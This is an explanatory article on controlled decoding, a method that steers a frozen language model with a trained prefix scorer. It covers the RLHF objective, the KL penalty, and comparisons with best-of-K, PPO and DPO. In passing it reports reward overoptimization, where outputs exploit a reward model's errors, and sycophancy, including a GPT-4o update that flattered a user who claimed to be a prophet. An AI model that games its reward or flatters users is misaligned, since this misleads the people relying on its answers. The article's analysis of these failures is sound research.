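# Controlled decoding: reward-guided alignment of language models at inference time

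## What problem does controlled decoding address?

Controlled decoding (CD) steers a language model's responses as it writes them, without changing the model. A second, separately trained network estimates how well an unfinished response is likely to turn out, and those estimates influence what comes next. Researchers at Google published the method in October 2023, and the final version, *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024), was presented at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. CD is an alternative to two older ways of getting responses that people prefer: retraining the model, or having it write several responses and keeping only the best.

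### From next-token prediction to human preferences

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the prompt and everything written so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software around it draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text, and repeats. If x is the prompt, y the complete response and y_t its t-th token, the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

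$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Researchers call a model's distribution over responses a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and write it as π. The base model, π_ref, is the policy to be improved. In most work on alignment, it has already learned from human-written examples how to answer questions.

A language model can predict the next token well without being useful. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives two models the same unfinished sentence about the US president in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B, a base model trained on web text, names George W. Bush and then continues with fragments about executive orders and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which has had the further training the book describes, answers in two sentences and stops.

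Part of that further training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its classic form comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers to roughly 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked alternative outputs for 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, the researchers trained the language model on 31,000 more prompts, using the reward model to score its outputs. The contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

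The reward model takes a prompt and a finished response and returns a single number, r(x, y). People find it hard to give such numbers consistently but easy to say which of two responses they prefer, so the training data consists of pairs. Rewards are usually linked to preferences by the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to y₂ is σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If the rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. If they differ by one point, the higher-scoring response has a 73% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Since the probabilities depend only on the difference between rewards, adding ten points to the reward of every response to a prompt would not change them.

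### Reward against drift

With a reward model in hand, RLHF looks for a policy that earns high reward without moving far from the base model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective in essentially this form:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y) \,\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

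D is the collection of prompts. The first term is the average reward when prompts come from D and responses come from the new policy π. D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far π has moved from the base model π_ref. It is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), the log of how many times likelier the new policy makes a response than the base model does. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows quickly when π favours responses that the base model would almost never write. The positive number β sets how strongly this divergence is penalised, so a smaller β lets the policy move further from the base model to gain reward.

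Suppose, for example, that the base model gives one of two answers to a prompt, A or B, each half the time, and the reward is 1 for A and 0 for B. The base model scores 0.5. A policy that gives A 90% of the time has a KL divergence of about 0.37, so with β = 1 it scores 0.9 − 0.37 = 0.53, slightly better than the base model. A policy that always gives A gets a reward of 1 but has a KL divergence of about 0.69, so it scores 0.31, worse than the base model. The best policy at this β gives A about 73% of the time.

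One reason to penalize drift from the original model is that a model optimized for a new goal can lose abilities it had before. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax" when InstructGPT's scores fell on the reading-comprehension tests SQuAD and DROP, the sentence-completion test HellaSwag, and French-to-English translation. They recovered much of the loss by mixing training on ordinary text into the reinforcement learning.

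There is some evidence that KL divergence tracks this kind of damage. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned small language models on mathematics, science questions and tool use, then tested them on older skills. A curve based only on KL divergence from the base model, measured on the new task, accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting, and for 96% in a toy experiment with images. They averaged the divergence over the base model's outputs, whereas the RLHF penalty averages it over the new model's. The pattern does not always hold. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, BioASQ, though with only six data points for each combination of model and task. All of these results come from changing the model's weights.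 A method that leaves the weights alone cannot make the model forget anything permanently, since switching the method off restores the old behaviour.

The other reason applies to every method that optimizes a learned reward. A reward model only approximates what people want, and it is most reliable on text like its training data. As outputs move further from what the base model usually writes, high scores increasingly come from the reward model's mistakes. Lambert's examples include long, confident answers that are no more helpful, and rare tokens repeated because they raise the score. Another example is sycophancy, which preference data can reinforce by overweighting supportiveness relative to accuracy. After an update in April 2025, GPT-4o told a user who claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet" that this was "incredibly powerful". Rafailov and colleagues argue that the KL term keeps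 the model near text on which the reward model is reliable, and also stops it from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers. According to Lambert, it remains the most popular safeguard of its kind in RLHF as of 2026. But it limits how far the policy moves from the base model whether or not the movement is an improvement.

### Two ways to raise the reward

Mudgal and colleagues divide the methods for making this trade into those that change the model's weights and those that leave the weights unchanged and add something at inference, when the model answers a user.

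Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the classic method for aligning a model by changing its weights. The model generates responses, and the reward model scores them. The training program subtracts a penalty for drift, then adjusts the weights to make better-than-expected responses more likely. The cycle repeats with new responses from the adjusted model. This takes a lot of computation, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) attributes to repeated sampling, repeated policy updates and the need to estimate a value function, a running forecast of reward that PPO uses to determine whether a response is better than expected.

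Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes most of that machinery. It starts from the known form of the best policy under the RLHF objective, which multiplies the base model's probability for each response by exp(r(x, y)/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. (The 73% in the toy case came from this formula.) The formula is hard to use directly because the rescaling requires a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged it to express the reward in terms of the best policy. The sum then cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, which leaves a simple loss to minimise on preference pairs. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the base model and lowers that of the rejected one. DPO needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Identity preference optimization (IPO) is a variant that drops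 the Bradley-Terry assumption to reduce overfitting to the preference labels.

Once training is over, all three take little compute to run. The new model writes one response, at the same speed as the old one, and the user can read it as it appears. But the reward is now built into the model. Suppose a company trains a model to be safe and later wants it to be safe and brief, or wants long answers on the desktop and short ones on phones. With PPO, each new mixture of goals requires another training run, and so does changing β.

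Best-of-K, also called best-of-N, is the simplest inference-time method. The base model writes K complete responses to the prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The model doesn't change, and an operator can swap the reward between requests. Lambert notes that related techniques are common in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computing power on each query. The selected responses still follow a different distribution from the base model's, so best-of-K also has a KL divergence and can be plotted on the same axes as PPO. Its drawbacks are that the model must generate K full responses for every one delivered and that the user waits longer.

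### A long essay, streamed to the reader

The delay is easiest to see with long text. A 2,000-word essay is about 2,700 tokens, which takes a model 54 seconds to write at 50 tokens a second. An ordinary model, retrained or not, shows its first word almost immediately, so the user can read while it writes. Best-of-16 has to generate about 43,000 tokens, and even if all sixteen drafts run in parallel, the user sees nothing for almost a minute because the reward model can't select a draft until they are all finished. The method also completes drafts that go wrong in the second paragraph, and it can't join the good opening of one draft to the good ending of another.

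With a reliable score for unfinished text, the model could write sixteen versions of the first paragraph, show the user the most promising one, and go on to the second. For the same K it would generate just as many tokens, but the user would wait for one paragraph instead of a whole essay, and every later paragraph would build on a selected one. However, the model cannot take back text it has already shown, so a bad score early on does lasting harm.

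The existing reward model can't be relied on to score a half-written essay, because it was trained only on finished responses. Designers usually compute its score from the network's internal state at the last token, so training did not constrain the score it would give after the second paragraph. It may give an essay a low score for lacking a conclusion that the writer has not reached yet. Theorists have proved that a reward model fitted to full responses can score prefixes arbitrarily.

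To choose what to write next, the decoder needs the reward that the finished response will earn on average if the base model continues from the current text. This is the value function, and CD trains an extra network, the prefix scorer, to approximate it. Even a sound judgment of the text so far could not replace the value function, which depends on how the base model would continue. For example, an opening that promises an elegant proof is a good start only if the base model can produce the proof.

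Both parts of that idea had precedents. PPO already trains a value function, but uses it only as a baseline during training. For problems with checkable answers, researchers had built what Lambert calls outcome reward models, which estimate after every token how likely the final answer is to be correct. An earlier method, FUDGE, used a scorer for partial text to steer generation. Mudgal and colleagues tied such a scorer to the RLHF objective and used it to guide a frozen model.

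In the October 2023 preprint, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues described CD as off-policy reinforcement learning, meaning that the prefix scorer could learn from text that the steered model had not written. They used the same description when a NeurIPS 2023 workshop on socially responsible language modelling selected the paper as a spotlight. The June 2024 version, a poster at ICML, starts instead from the tradeoff between reward and KL divergence, formulated token by token, and its abstract describes a method "provably sampling from a solution to the RL objective". This version also adds a thirteenth author, Trevor Strohman, and broadens the experiments to include comparisons with DPO and IPO, a summarization task, and a test of whether a prefix scorer trained for one base model still works on another.

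## How does the prefix scorer learn, and how does it steer the text?

The prefix scorer approximates the value function, the average final reward when the base model writes the rest. If s is the prompt plus the text so far and y is the finished response, the value function is

$$V^*(s) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)}\big[\, r(x,y) \,\big]$$

Suppose the base model would finish a half-written response in one of two ways, equally often, with rewards of 0.2 and 0.8. The value of the half-written response is the average of those rewards, 0.5. The value of a complete response is its own reward, because there is nothing left to average over.

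According to the survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), this average is the best possible score for a prefix when a search commits to that prefix and draws one completion from it. The survey also describes how to estimate the average without training anything, by having the model complete the prefix many times and taking the mean reward. This is far too slow for steering, because testing 50 candidate tokens with 20 completions each, at every step of a 500-token answer, would take half a million completions. The prefix scorer, written V_θ with θ for its weights, estimates the average directly.

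Values at successive steps fit together. If z is a possible next token and sz is the text with z added, then

$$V^*(s) = \sum_z \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z \mid s)\, V^*(sz)$$

This is a form of the Bellman identity, a basic equation of reinforcement learning. Suppose the base model can write one of three tokens next, A, B or C, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the values after them are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. The value before the choice is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.39. The most likely token, A, has the lowest value, so a decoder can raise the expected value above 0.39 by choosing A less often.

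### The best next-token distribution

How much less often depends on the price of drifting from the base model. For any policy π that picks the next token, Mudgal and colleagues define the advantage A as the gain in expected value over the base model, and D as the KL divergence of that single choice:

$$A(s;\pi) = \sum_z \pi(z \mid s)\, V^*(sz) - V^*(s), \qquad D(s;\pi) = \sum_z \pi(z \mid s) \log \frac{\pi(z \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z \mid s)}$$

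The base model itself scores zero on both. The objective combines them:

$$J_\lambda(s;\pi) = \lambda\, A(s;\pi) - D(s;\pi)$$

The parameter λ sets how strong the steering is. It corresponds to 1/β in the RLHF objective, so a larger λ permits more drift from the base model. But J measures drift only at the next token and assumes that the unsteered base model generates everything after it, so its solution may not be the best policy for RLHF.

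Theorem 2.1 of the paper gives the one policy that maximises J:

$$\pi^*_\lambda(z \mid s) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z \mid s)\, e^{\lambda V^*(sz)}$$

To prove it, write out J and gather everything that depends on the next token into one sum:

$$J_\lambda(s;\pi) = \sum_z \pi(z \mid s) \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z \mid s)\, e^{\lambda V^*(sz)}}{\pi(z \mid s)} - \lambda V^*(s)$$

The numerators inside the logarithm are not a probability distribution, because they don't add up to one. Call their sum Z and divide each by Z, which gives a proper distribution q. Each numerator is then Z times q, and the objective becomes

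$$J_\lambda(s;\pi) = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid s)\big) + \log Z - \lambda V^*(s)$$

Only the first term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So J reaches its maximum exactly when π equals q.

With λ = 2, the three tokens come out like this:

| Next token | Base probability | Value | exp(2 × value) | Product | New probability |
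|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.49 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 3.32 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 6.05 | 0.60 | 0.24 |

The expected value rises from 0.39 to 0.53, with a KL divergence of about 0.14 and a J of about 0.13. Always choosing C would raise the expected value to 0.9, but the divergence would be 2.30 and J would fall to −1.28, far worse than leaving the base model unchanged.

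Only the differences between values affect the token probabilities, so the arbitrary constant in a Bradley-Terry reward has no effect. B's value exceeds A's by 0.4, which multiplies the odds of B against A by e^0.8, or about 2.2. A token with zero probability under the base model stays at zero, however high its value.

### Learning from final rewards

The theorem assumes exact values, but a trained scorer only estimates them. The simpler of CD's two training methods adapts FUDGE, short for "future discriminators for generation". Yang and Klein (2021) trained a classifier to predict from unfinished text whether the finished text would have some attribute, such as formality. They used every prefix of a labelled text as a training example, with the full text's label. To generate text, they followed Bayes' rule: they multiplied the base model's probability for each next token by the classifier's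 probability that the attribute would hold given that token, then rescaled the results to sum to one.

Because the labels describe the finished text, the classifier can favour words that prepare for a later word. In one test, FUDGE had to complete a couplet with a ten-syllable line rhyming with "fear". After seven syllables, writing "clear" would have ended the line too early. FUDGE wrote "pretty" first, which made "clear" the tenth syllable.

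CD-FUDGE keeps this way of building training examples but predicts a numerical reward instead of a yes-or-no label, and it steers with the exponential rule of Theorem 2.1. The base model writes responses to a set of prompts, and the reward model scores them. The scorer then learns to predict the final reward from every prefix. If s_t is the prompt plus the first t tokens of response y, the loss for that response is

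$$\ell_F(x,y;\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_t \big( V_\theta(s_t) - r(x,y) \big)^2$$

A single final reward is weak evidence of an early prefix's value, since the rest of the response could have gone differently. Suppose the reward is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one. The prefix from the example has a value of 0.39, so the target is 1 in 39% of samples and 0 in the rest. The target is unbiased because its mean equals the prefix's value. The mean is also the guess with the smallest average squared error, so with enough samples the estimate should settle at 0.39. But the target is very noisy, with a standard deviation of 0.49, and a long prefix seldom occurs twice in the data, so the network has to average over similar prefixes.

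The sampled responses must come from the base model. If a stronger model wrote them, the scorer would learn how well a prefix turns out when that model finishes it.

Mudgal and colleagues prove that training with this loss converges to the weights that bring the scorer closest to V*. They first show that the noisy gradient used to adjust the weights equals the ideal gradient on average. The rest of the proof relies on regularity assumptions, including limits on the size of the gradients. The most demanding is the Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality, under which the loss can be flat only at its lowest value, so training can't get stuck before reaching it. This is a strong assumption for a large neural network. Even the best weights give V* exactly only if the network can represent it.

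### Learning from the scorer's own estimates

CD-Q turns the Bellman identity into a training target. Instead of the final reward, the target v_t at each unfinished prefix is the average of the scorer's own estimates one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities:

$$v_t = \begin{cases} \sum_z \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z \mid s_t)\, V_\theta(s_t z) & \text{if the response continues} \\ r(x,y) & \text{if it has ended} \end{cases}$$

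The loss is again half the sum of squared errors, with v_t in place of the reward. The training program treats v_t as a constant during each update, so the estimate at s_t moves towards the later estimates, not the reverse. Real rewards enter only where responses end, and repeated updates carry their information backwards from nearly finished text towards the opening words.

CD-Q resembles deep Q-learning, or DQN, which *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced for learning to play video games from stored experience. DQN's target assumes that the next action will be the one with the highest estimated value, while CD-Q's target averages over the base model's possible next tokens, because V* describes what the base model would do.

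Averaging removes most of the noise. If the scorer has the right values for tokens A, B and C, the CD-Q target is exactly 0.39 every time. If it gives all three a value of 0.5, the target is 0.5 every time, and more updates at that prefix alone won't help, because the correction has to come from later in the response. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this as a general tradeoff, in which such targets have low variance but also a bias that shrinks as the estimates improve.

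CD-Q can also learn from stored responses that another model wrote, because the target uses the base model's probabilities whichever model produced the text. Training therefore needs those probabilities at every prefix, along with the scorer's estimate for every possible next token. Each stored response contains only one next token at each point, so the scorer's estimates for the other tokens depend on what it has learned from other text.

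Training a network on its own estimates can also make them diverge. A network represents neighbouring prefixes similarly, so raising the estimate for one tends to raise the estimate for the next, which raises the target for the first. Wang and Ueda (2021), in *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm*, show that errors can grow exponentially this way. DQN usually computes targets with an older copy of the network, refreshed every few thousand updates, which makes divergence less likely but still possible. Wang and Ueda changed the loss so that refreshing the copy cannot increase it, which guarantees that the loss keeps falling. Mudgal and colleagues cite this work when they say that a modified CD-Q can be shown to converge, but they do not prove convergence for the version they used. A falling loss also does not guarantee that the estimates reach V*.

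Recent work does not settle which target is better. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) favours the one-step target. A robot scorer trained on final outcomes rated a successful attempt highly from the start, when success was still uncertain. The one-step version kept its rating low until the robot had grasped and placed the object. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) reports the opposite for language models. Training the critic, the value network used in reinforcement learning, on final rewards made learning more stable than training it on a target built partly from its own estimates. The critic soon predicted the second target almost perfectly, but that target was biased, and the language model's training stayed unstable. *Le Critique* (2026) also trains its value models on final rewards alone. However, both language-model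 papers use their critics to adjust a model's weights, where an error may matter less than in a scorer that picks the words. The CD preprint suggested starting with final rewards to speed up learning, then switching to the one-step target.

Neither target guarantees a useful scorer. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used CD-Q's target with two newer base models. They got higher rewards with Qwen3-8B but no meaningful gain with Llama3-8B-Instruct, even after doubling the training data. They suspect that Llama's responses to the training prompts differed too much from its responses to the test prompts.

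### Steering token by token

Tokenwise CD applies Theorem 2.1 with the scorer's estimates in place of the true values:

1. Run the base model on the text so far to get a probability for every possible next token.
2. Run the prefix scorer to get a value for the text with each of those tokens added.
3. Multiply each probability by exp(λ × value), and rescale so that the results add up to one.
4. Draw a token from the new distribution and append it. Stop if it ends the response; otherwise return to step 1.

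An operator can change λ from one request to the next without retraining anything. They can also combine a scorer for safety with one for brevity by adding the two scorers' values in any proportion, because the average of a weighted sum of rewards is the weighted sum of their averages.

The amount of computation depends on how the scorer produces its values. Mudgal and colleagues count one scorer call per token, which requires a network that processes the text once and outputs a value for every token in the vocabulary. Other scorers process the text with one candidate token attached and output a single value, so 50 candidates take 50 passes. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens, 2024) puts CD in this slower group, which contradicts Mudgal and colleagues' count.

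The faster design is less flexible because it computes each value from one vector that summarises the text and another that represents the token. This limits how intricately a token's value can depend on its context. Troshin and colleagues give the example of a rule that allows only some pairings of first name and surname, so the right score for a surname depends entirely on the name before it. Despite this limit, a one-pass scorer trained to imitate a slower one performed about as well in their tests on reducing toxicity and controlling sentiment.

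Scoring only the likelier tokens also saves computation. Yang and Klein considered the 200 likeliest at each step. Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, scored each candidate separately but stored the scorer's computations on earlier text, so it only had to process the new token. With GPT-2 Small as the scorer, generation took 3.4 times as much computation as usual for GPT-2 Large, but only 1.03 times as much for the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA. Wang and colleagues went further and built their scorer on the base model's last hidden layer, which the base model has to compute anyway. They also timed ARGS, a related method that runs a full reward model on each candidate. Going from 10 candidates to 20 raised its average time per response from 29.5 to 54.7 seconds.

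### Steering block by block

Blockwise CD uses the same scorer but leaves the base model's probabilities as they are:

1. From the text so far, sample K separate continuations of M tokens each from the base model. A continuation may stop early if the response ends.
2. Score the text with each continuation added.
3. Keep the continuation with the highest score and discard the others.
4. Stop if the one you kept ends the response; otherwise return to step 1.

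Blockwise CD has no λ. Instead, a larger K makes the selection stricter and generally takes the output further from the base model. The effect can be similar to that of tokenwise CD, as the three-token example shows. With blocks of one token and K = 2, A is chosen only if both samples are A, which happens 36% of the time. C is chosen whenever it appears, which happens 19% of the time, and B is chosen the remaining 45%. Tokenwise CD with λ = 2 chose A 36% of the time, C 24% and B 40%. Blockwise CD needs only the ability to sample continuations of a given text, so it can also steer a model whose next-token probabilities are hidden.

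If the block length M is at least the length of the longest response, all K samples are complete after one round. The value of a complete response is its reward, so keeping the sample with the highest value is the same as best-of-K, provided the scorer ranks finished responses as the reward model does. Shorter blocks allow more frequent selection, but each choice then depends on predicting the final reward from an incomplete response.

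The table uses the 2,700-token essay again, generated at 50 tokens a second, with K = 16 and the 32-token blocks that Mudgal and colleagues generally used. It assumes that the samples run in parallel and that the tokenwise scorer needs one call per token. The waiting times don't include scoring.

| Method | Tokens generated | Scorer or reward-model calls | Wait for the first text |
|---|---|---|---|
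| Base model alone | 2,700 | 0 | 0.02 seconds |
| Tokenwise CD | 2,700 | 2,700 | 0.02 seconds |
| Blockwise CD | about 43,200 | 1,360 | 0.64 seconds |
| Best-of-16 | about 43,200 | 16 | 54 seconds |

A blockwise CD call scores 32 new tokens, while a reward-model call in best-of-K scores a whole essay, so the two methods score about the same amount of text if the prefix scorer caches its earlier computation. Tokenwise CD needs much less computation than either. Even with a scorer as large as the base model, one call per token roughly doubles the computation, whereas K = 16 multiplies the amount of text generated by sixteen. Blockwise CD must match best-of-K's reward with a smaller K to reduce computation as well as waiting time.

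## How did it compare with best-of-K and PPO?

When the goal was longer responses, blockwise CD matched best-of-K while generating about an eighth as much text. When the reward came from human preferences, blockwise CD did worse than best-of-K but beat PPO in the only such task where the researchers tested both CD and PPO. The results for tokenwise CD were less convincing.

### The models, tasks and judge

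Mudgal and colleagues used PaLM 2-XXS, a very small model from Google's 2023 PaLM 2 family, as both the base model and the starting point for the prefix scorer. They tested it on three tasks.

In the length task, the model replied to Reddit conversations, and the reward was log(T/1024) for a reply of T tokens, so doubling a reply's length always added 0.69. Few people want longer replies from a chatbot, but a program can compute this reward exactly, so high scores can't come from a reward model's mistakes. The HH task used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, in which people chose between two replies from an AI assistant. The summarization task used TL;DR, in which people chose between two summaries of a Reddit post. For HH and TL;DR, the researchers trained reward models on these choices, again starting from PaLM 2-XXS.

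A reward model's scores are unreliable for text that a decoder has optimized against them, so the researchers used a larger model, PaLM 2-L, to compare each method's responses with the base model's. A method's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins, so 50% means no improvement. The researchers prompted PaLM 2-L to choose the response that was more "helpful, polite, honest, sophisticated, emotionally aware, and humble-but-knowledgeable". The prompt for summaries listed the same qualities but not brevity or coverage of the post's main points, so the summarization win rates measure summary quality only loosely.

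The researchers varied λ for tokenwise CD, K for blockwise CD and best-of-K, and the KL penalty for PPO, and plotted reward or win rate against KL divergence. The better method has the higher curve at the same KL.

### Putting best-of-K on the KL axis

For PPO or tokenwise CD, one can estimate the KL divergence by sampling responses and comparing their log-probabilities under the two policies. This is hard for best-of-K, because the chance of returning a given response depends on the rewards of all the others that the base model might have written. The researchers used a formula instead:

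$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_K \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le \log K - \frac{K-1}{K}$$

To derive it, rank all possible responses to a prompt by reward and place them along a line from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), giving each a stretch as long as its probability. A draw from the base model is then equally likely to land anywhere on the line. The best of K draws lands at position u with density Ku^(K−1), which is concentrated near 1. The KL divergence of that density from the flat one is

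$$\int_0^1 K u^{K-1} \log\big(K u^{K-1}\big)\, du = \log K - \frac{K-1}{K}$$

Many papers treated this as the exact divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound, because all the positions within one response's stretch produce the same text. If the base model has just two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69, but the formula gives 2.93 at K = 50 and keeps growing with K. The bound is close when the base model is unlikely to write the same response twice in K attempts.

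Blockwise CD runs a small best-of-K contest for every block, and the divergences of successive blocks add up. Its bound is therefore the one above multiplied by the average number of blocks in a response:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \le \mathbb{E}\left[\left\lceil \frac{|y|}{M} \right\rceil\right]\left(\log K - \frac{K-1}{K}\right)$$

Here |y| is the length of the response, M is the block length, and the brackets around the fraction mean rounding up. With K = 6, one block contributes log 6 − 5/6 = 0.96, so three 32-token blocks come to 2.88, almost the same as the value for best-of-50. But for a 96-token response, best-of-50 generates 4,800 tokens, while blockwise CD generates only 576.

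Six samples per block work this well because the choices combine. If each block contributed independently to the reward, picking the best of six samples for each of three blocks would find the best of 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible responses. But real blocks depend on one another, and the choices are only as good as the prefix scorer.

### Longer responses

In the length task, blockwise CD-Q with K = 6 achieved about the same reward as best-of-K with K = 50, and both had a better reward-KL trade-off than PPO, DPO and IPO. In the October 2023 preprint, tokenwise CD also beat PPO, whichever way the researchers trained the scorer.

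Blockwise CD-FUDGE did worse. To find out why, Mudgal and colleagues had both scorers predict the length of finished responses from the test set, and CD-FUDGE's predictions were noisier. They suspect that this noise explains the difference. That would make sense because blockwise CD keeps the highest-scoring of several blocks, and when scores are noisy, the highest one tends to be too high.

### Human preferences

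In the HH task, blockwise CD beat PPO and IPO, but neither scorer brought it level with best-of-K. Tokenwise CD helped little.

Weak prefix scorers probably account for much of the gap. On pairs of responses from the HH test set, the reward model agreed with the human choice 71% of the time and the prefix scorers about 63%, where guessing would give 50%. These responses were finished, so a perfect scorer would have matched the reward model exactly. The scorers had not fully learned the reward even for finished responses, and predicting it from unfinished ones is harder. The preprint reported a similar gap for safety and attributed it to noisy training data. Best-of-K avoids this problem because it uses the reward model directly.

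On summarization, blockwise CD-Q again did better than IPO but worse than best-of-K. The researchers did not test PPO on summaries, so the evidence that CD beats PPO comes from the other two tasks.

Another, more worrying result in the preprint comes from an experiment that steered towards safety alone, using a reward model based on PaLM 2-XXS. A separately trained reward model based on the larger PaLM 2-XS then scored the responses. The table shows tokenwise CD's average safety scores, each over 1,000 responses. Higher is safer, and the base model scores 1.

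| Steering strength | CD-Q, scored by the reward model used for steering | CD-Q, scored by the independent model | CD-FUDGE, scored by the reward model used for steering | CD-FUDGE, scored by the independent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.066 | 0.948 | 1.034 | 0.981 |
| 0.15 | 1.002 | 0.961 | 0.965 | 0.959 |
| 0.20 | 0.997 | 1.023 | 1.034 | 0.964 |
| 2.00 | not reported | 0.731 | not reported | 0.836 |

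The independent model usually scored responses as less safe after steering towards safety. Mudgal and colleagues attributed this partly to overoptimization, where the decoder exploits errors in the reward model used to steer it. The first row fits that explanation, but CD-Q's scores at strength 0.20 show the opposite pattern. At strength 2.00, scores are missing, so we can't tell overoptimization from text that had simply become worse. Gains were small and erratic even on the reward model used for steering, which again suggests weak scorers.

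### Reusing a scorer

The preprint also combined its safety and length scorers in blockwise CD, without retraining either. Giving weight to length made responses longer and lowered the safety win rate. Best-of-K made responses about three times as long even when it selected for safety alone, while blockwise CD's stayed about the same length. The researchers suggested that the safety reward might be spuriously correlated with length. The independent reward model learned from the same kind of data, so it plausibly shared that bias. If it did, some of best-of-K's lead on safety may have come from its longer responses.

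The researchers trained the prefix scorer for one base model, but it also benefited other PaLM 2 models without retraining. They did not test it on models from other families, which may finish the same text quite differently.

The scorer also worked on models already fine-tuned with DPO. Blockwise CD-Q with K = 8 on a DPO model performed as well as K = 32 on the original base model. In another comparison, with four DPO checkpoints, a K as low as 4 gave a win rate of about 70%, which required K = 32 without DPO. A developer could thus get part of the improvement from training, which happens once, and use fewer samples on every request. The KL values for these combinations are rough because the researchers added DPO's own divergence to the blockwise bound. DPO's divergence is an average over the DPO model's responses, and steering changes which responses appear.

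Shorter blocks generally gave a worse trade-off between win rate and KL. That is consistent with best-of-K's lead on HH, since blockwise CD becomes best-of-K when one block covers the whole response.

The comparison looks better for blockwise CD on a fixed computing budget. Best-of-6 can't exceed a KL divergence of 0.96, however good its reward model. Blockwise CD with K = 6 can reach 2.88 over three blocks while generating the same number of tokens. Beirami and colleagues say that it generally reaches similar trade-offs to best-of-K with a tenth as many samples. Whether the extra divergence increases reward depends on the scorer.

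### How fair was the comparison?

CD's lead over PPO is more credible because the plots put CD at a disadvantage in two ways. The KL values are upper bounds for best-of-K and blockwise CD but estimates for PPO, so the true curves for best-of-K and blockwise CD are at least as good as the published ones. Mudgal and colleagues point out that the plots also favour PPO by measuring the divergence of whole responses, which PPO's training objective penalizes directly, while CD's objective penalizes divergence one token at a time.

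The bounds are less helpful for comparing blockwise CD with best-of-K. A model is more likely to repeat a 32-token block than a whole response, so the blockwise bound may overstate the drift by more.

It is also unclear how useful KL divergence is for comparing methods that work so differently. PPO typically ends up with a much higher KL divergence than best-of-K, as Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that reinforcement learning needed more KL than best-of-K both to improve the true reward and to start reducing it through overoptimization. Yet the reward model's score and the true score were related in a similar way for both methods. Some of PPO's drift may therefore be harmless. If so, a plot against KL makes PPO look worse than it would be in use.

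The comparison's other weaknesses are more obvious. The base model was tiny even by 2023 standards, and its responses were short. The judge was another PaLM 2 model, which may share biases with the models it judged, and no people rated the HH or summarization outputs. According to the preprint, the researchers had not explored latency or throughput, so their case that the method uses less compute is based on counts of tokens and scorer calls.

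### Why best-of-K is hard to beat

PPO is trained to trade off reward against KL divergence, and its target policy has the highest expected reward possible at its KL divergence. Best-of-K, which involves no training of the language model, can therefore beat PPO at this trade-off only if PPO's training has fallen short of that target.

Best-of-K can earn nearly as much reward as the best policy under the same limit on KL divergence. In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) studied a simplified model that draws every token independently from the same distribution, with a reward that is a sum over tokens. They proved that, as responses get longer, best-of-K with K = e^Δ earns essentially the same reward as the best policy with a KL divergence of at most Δ. In an example with a three-token vocabulary and ten-token responses, K of about 3 already came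 very close to the optimum.

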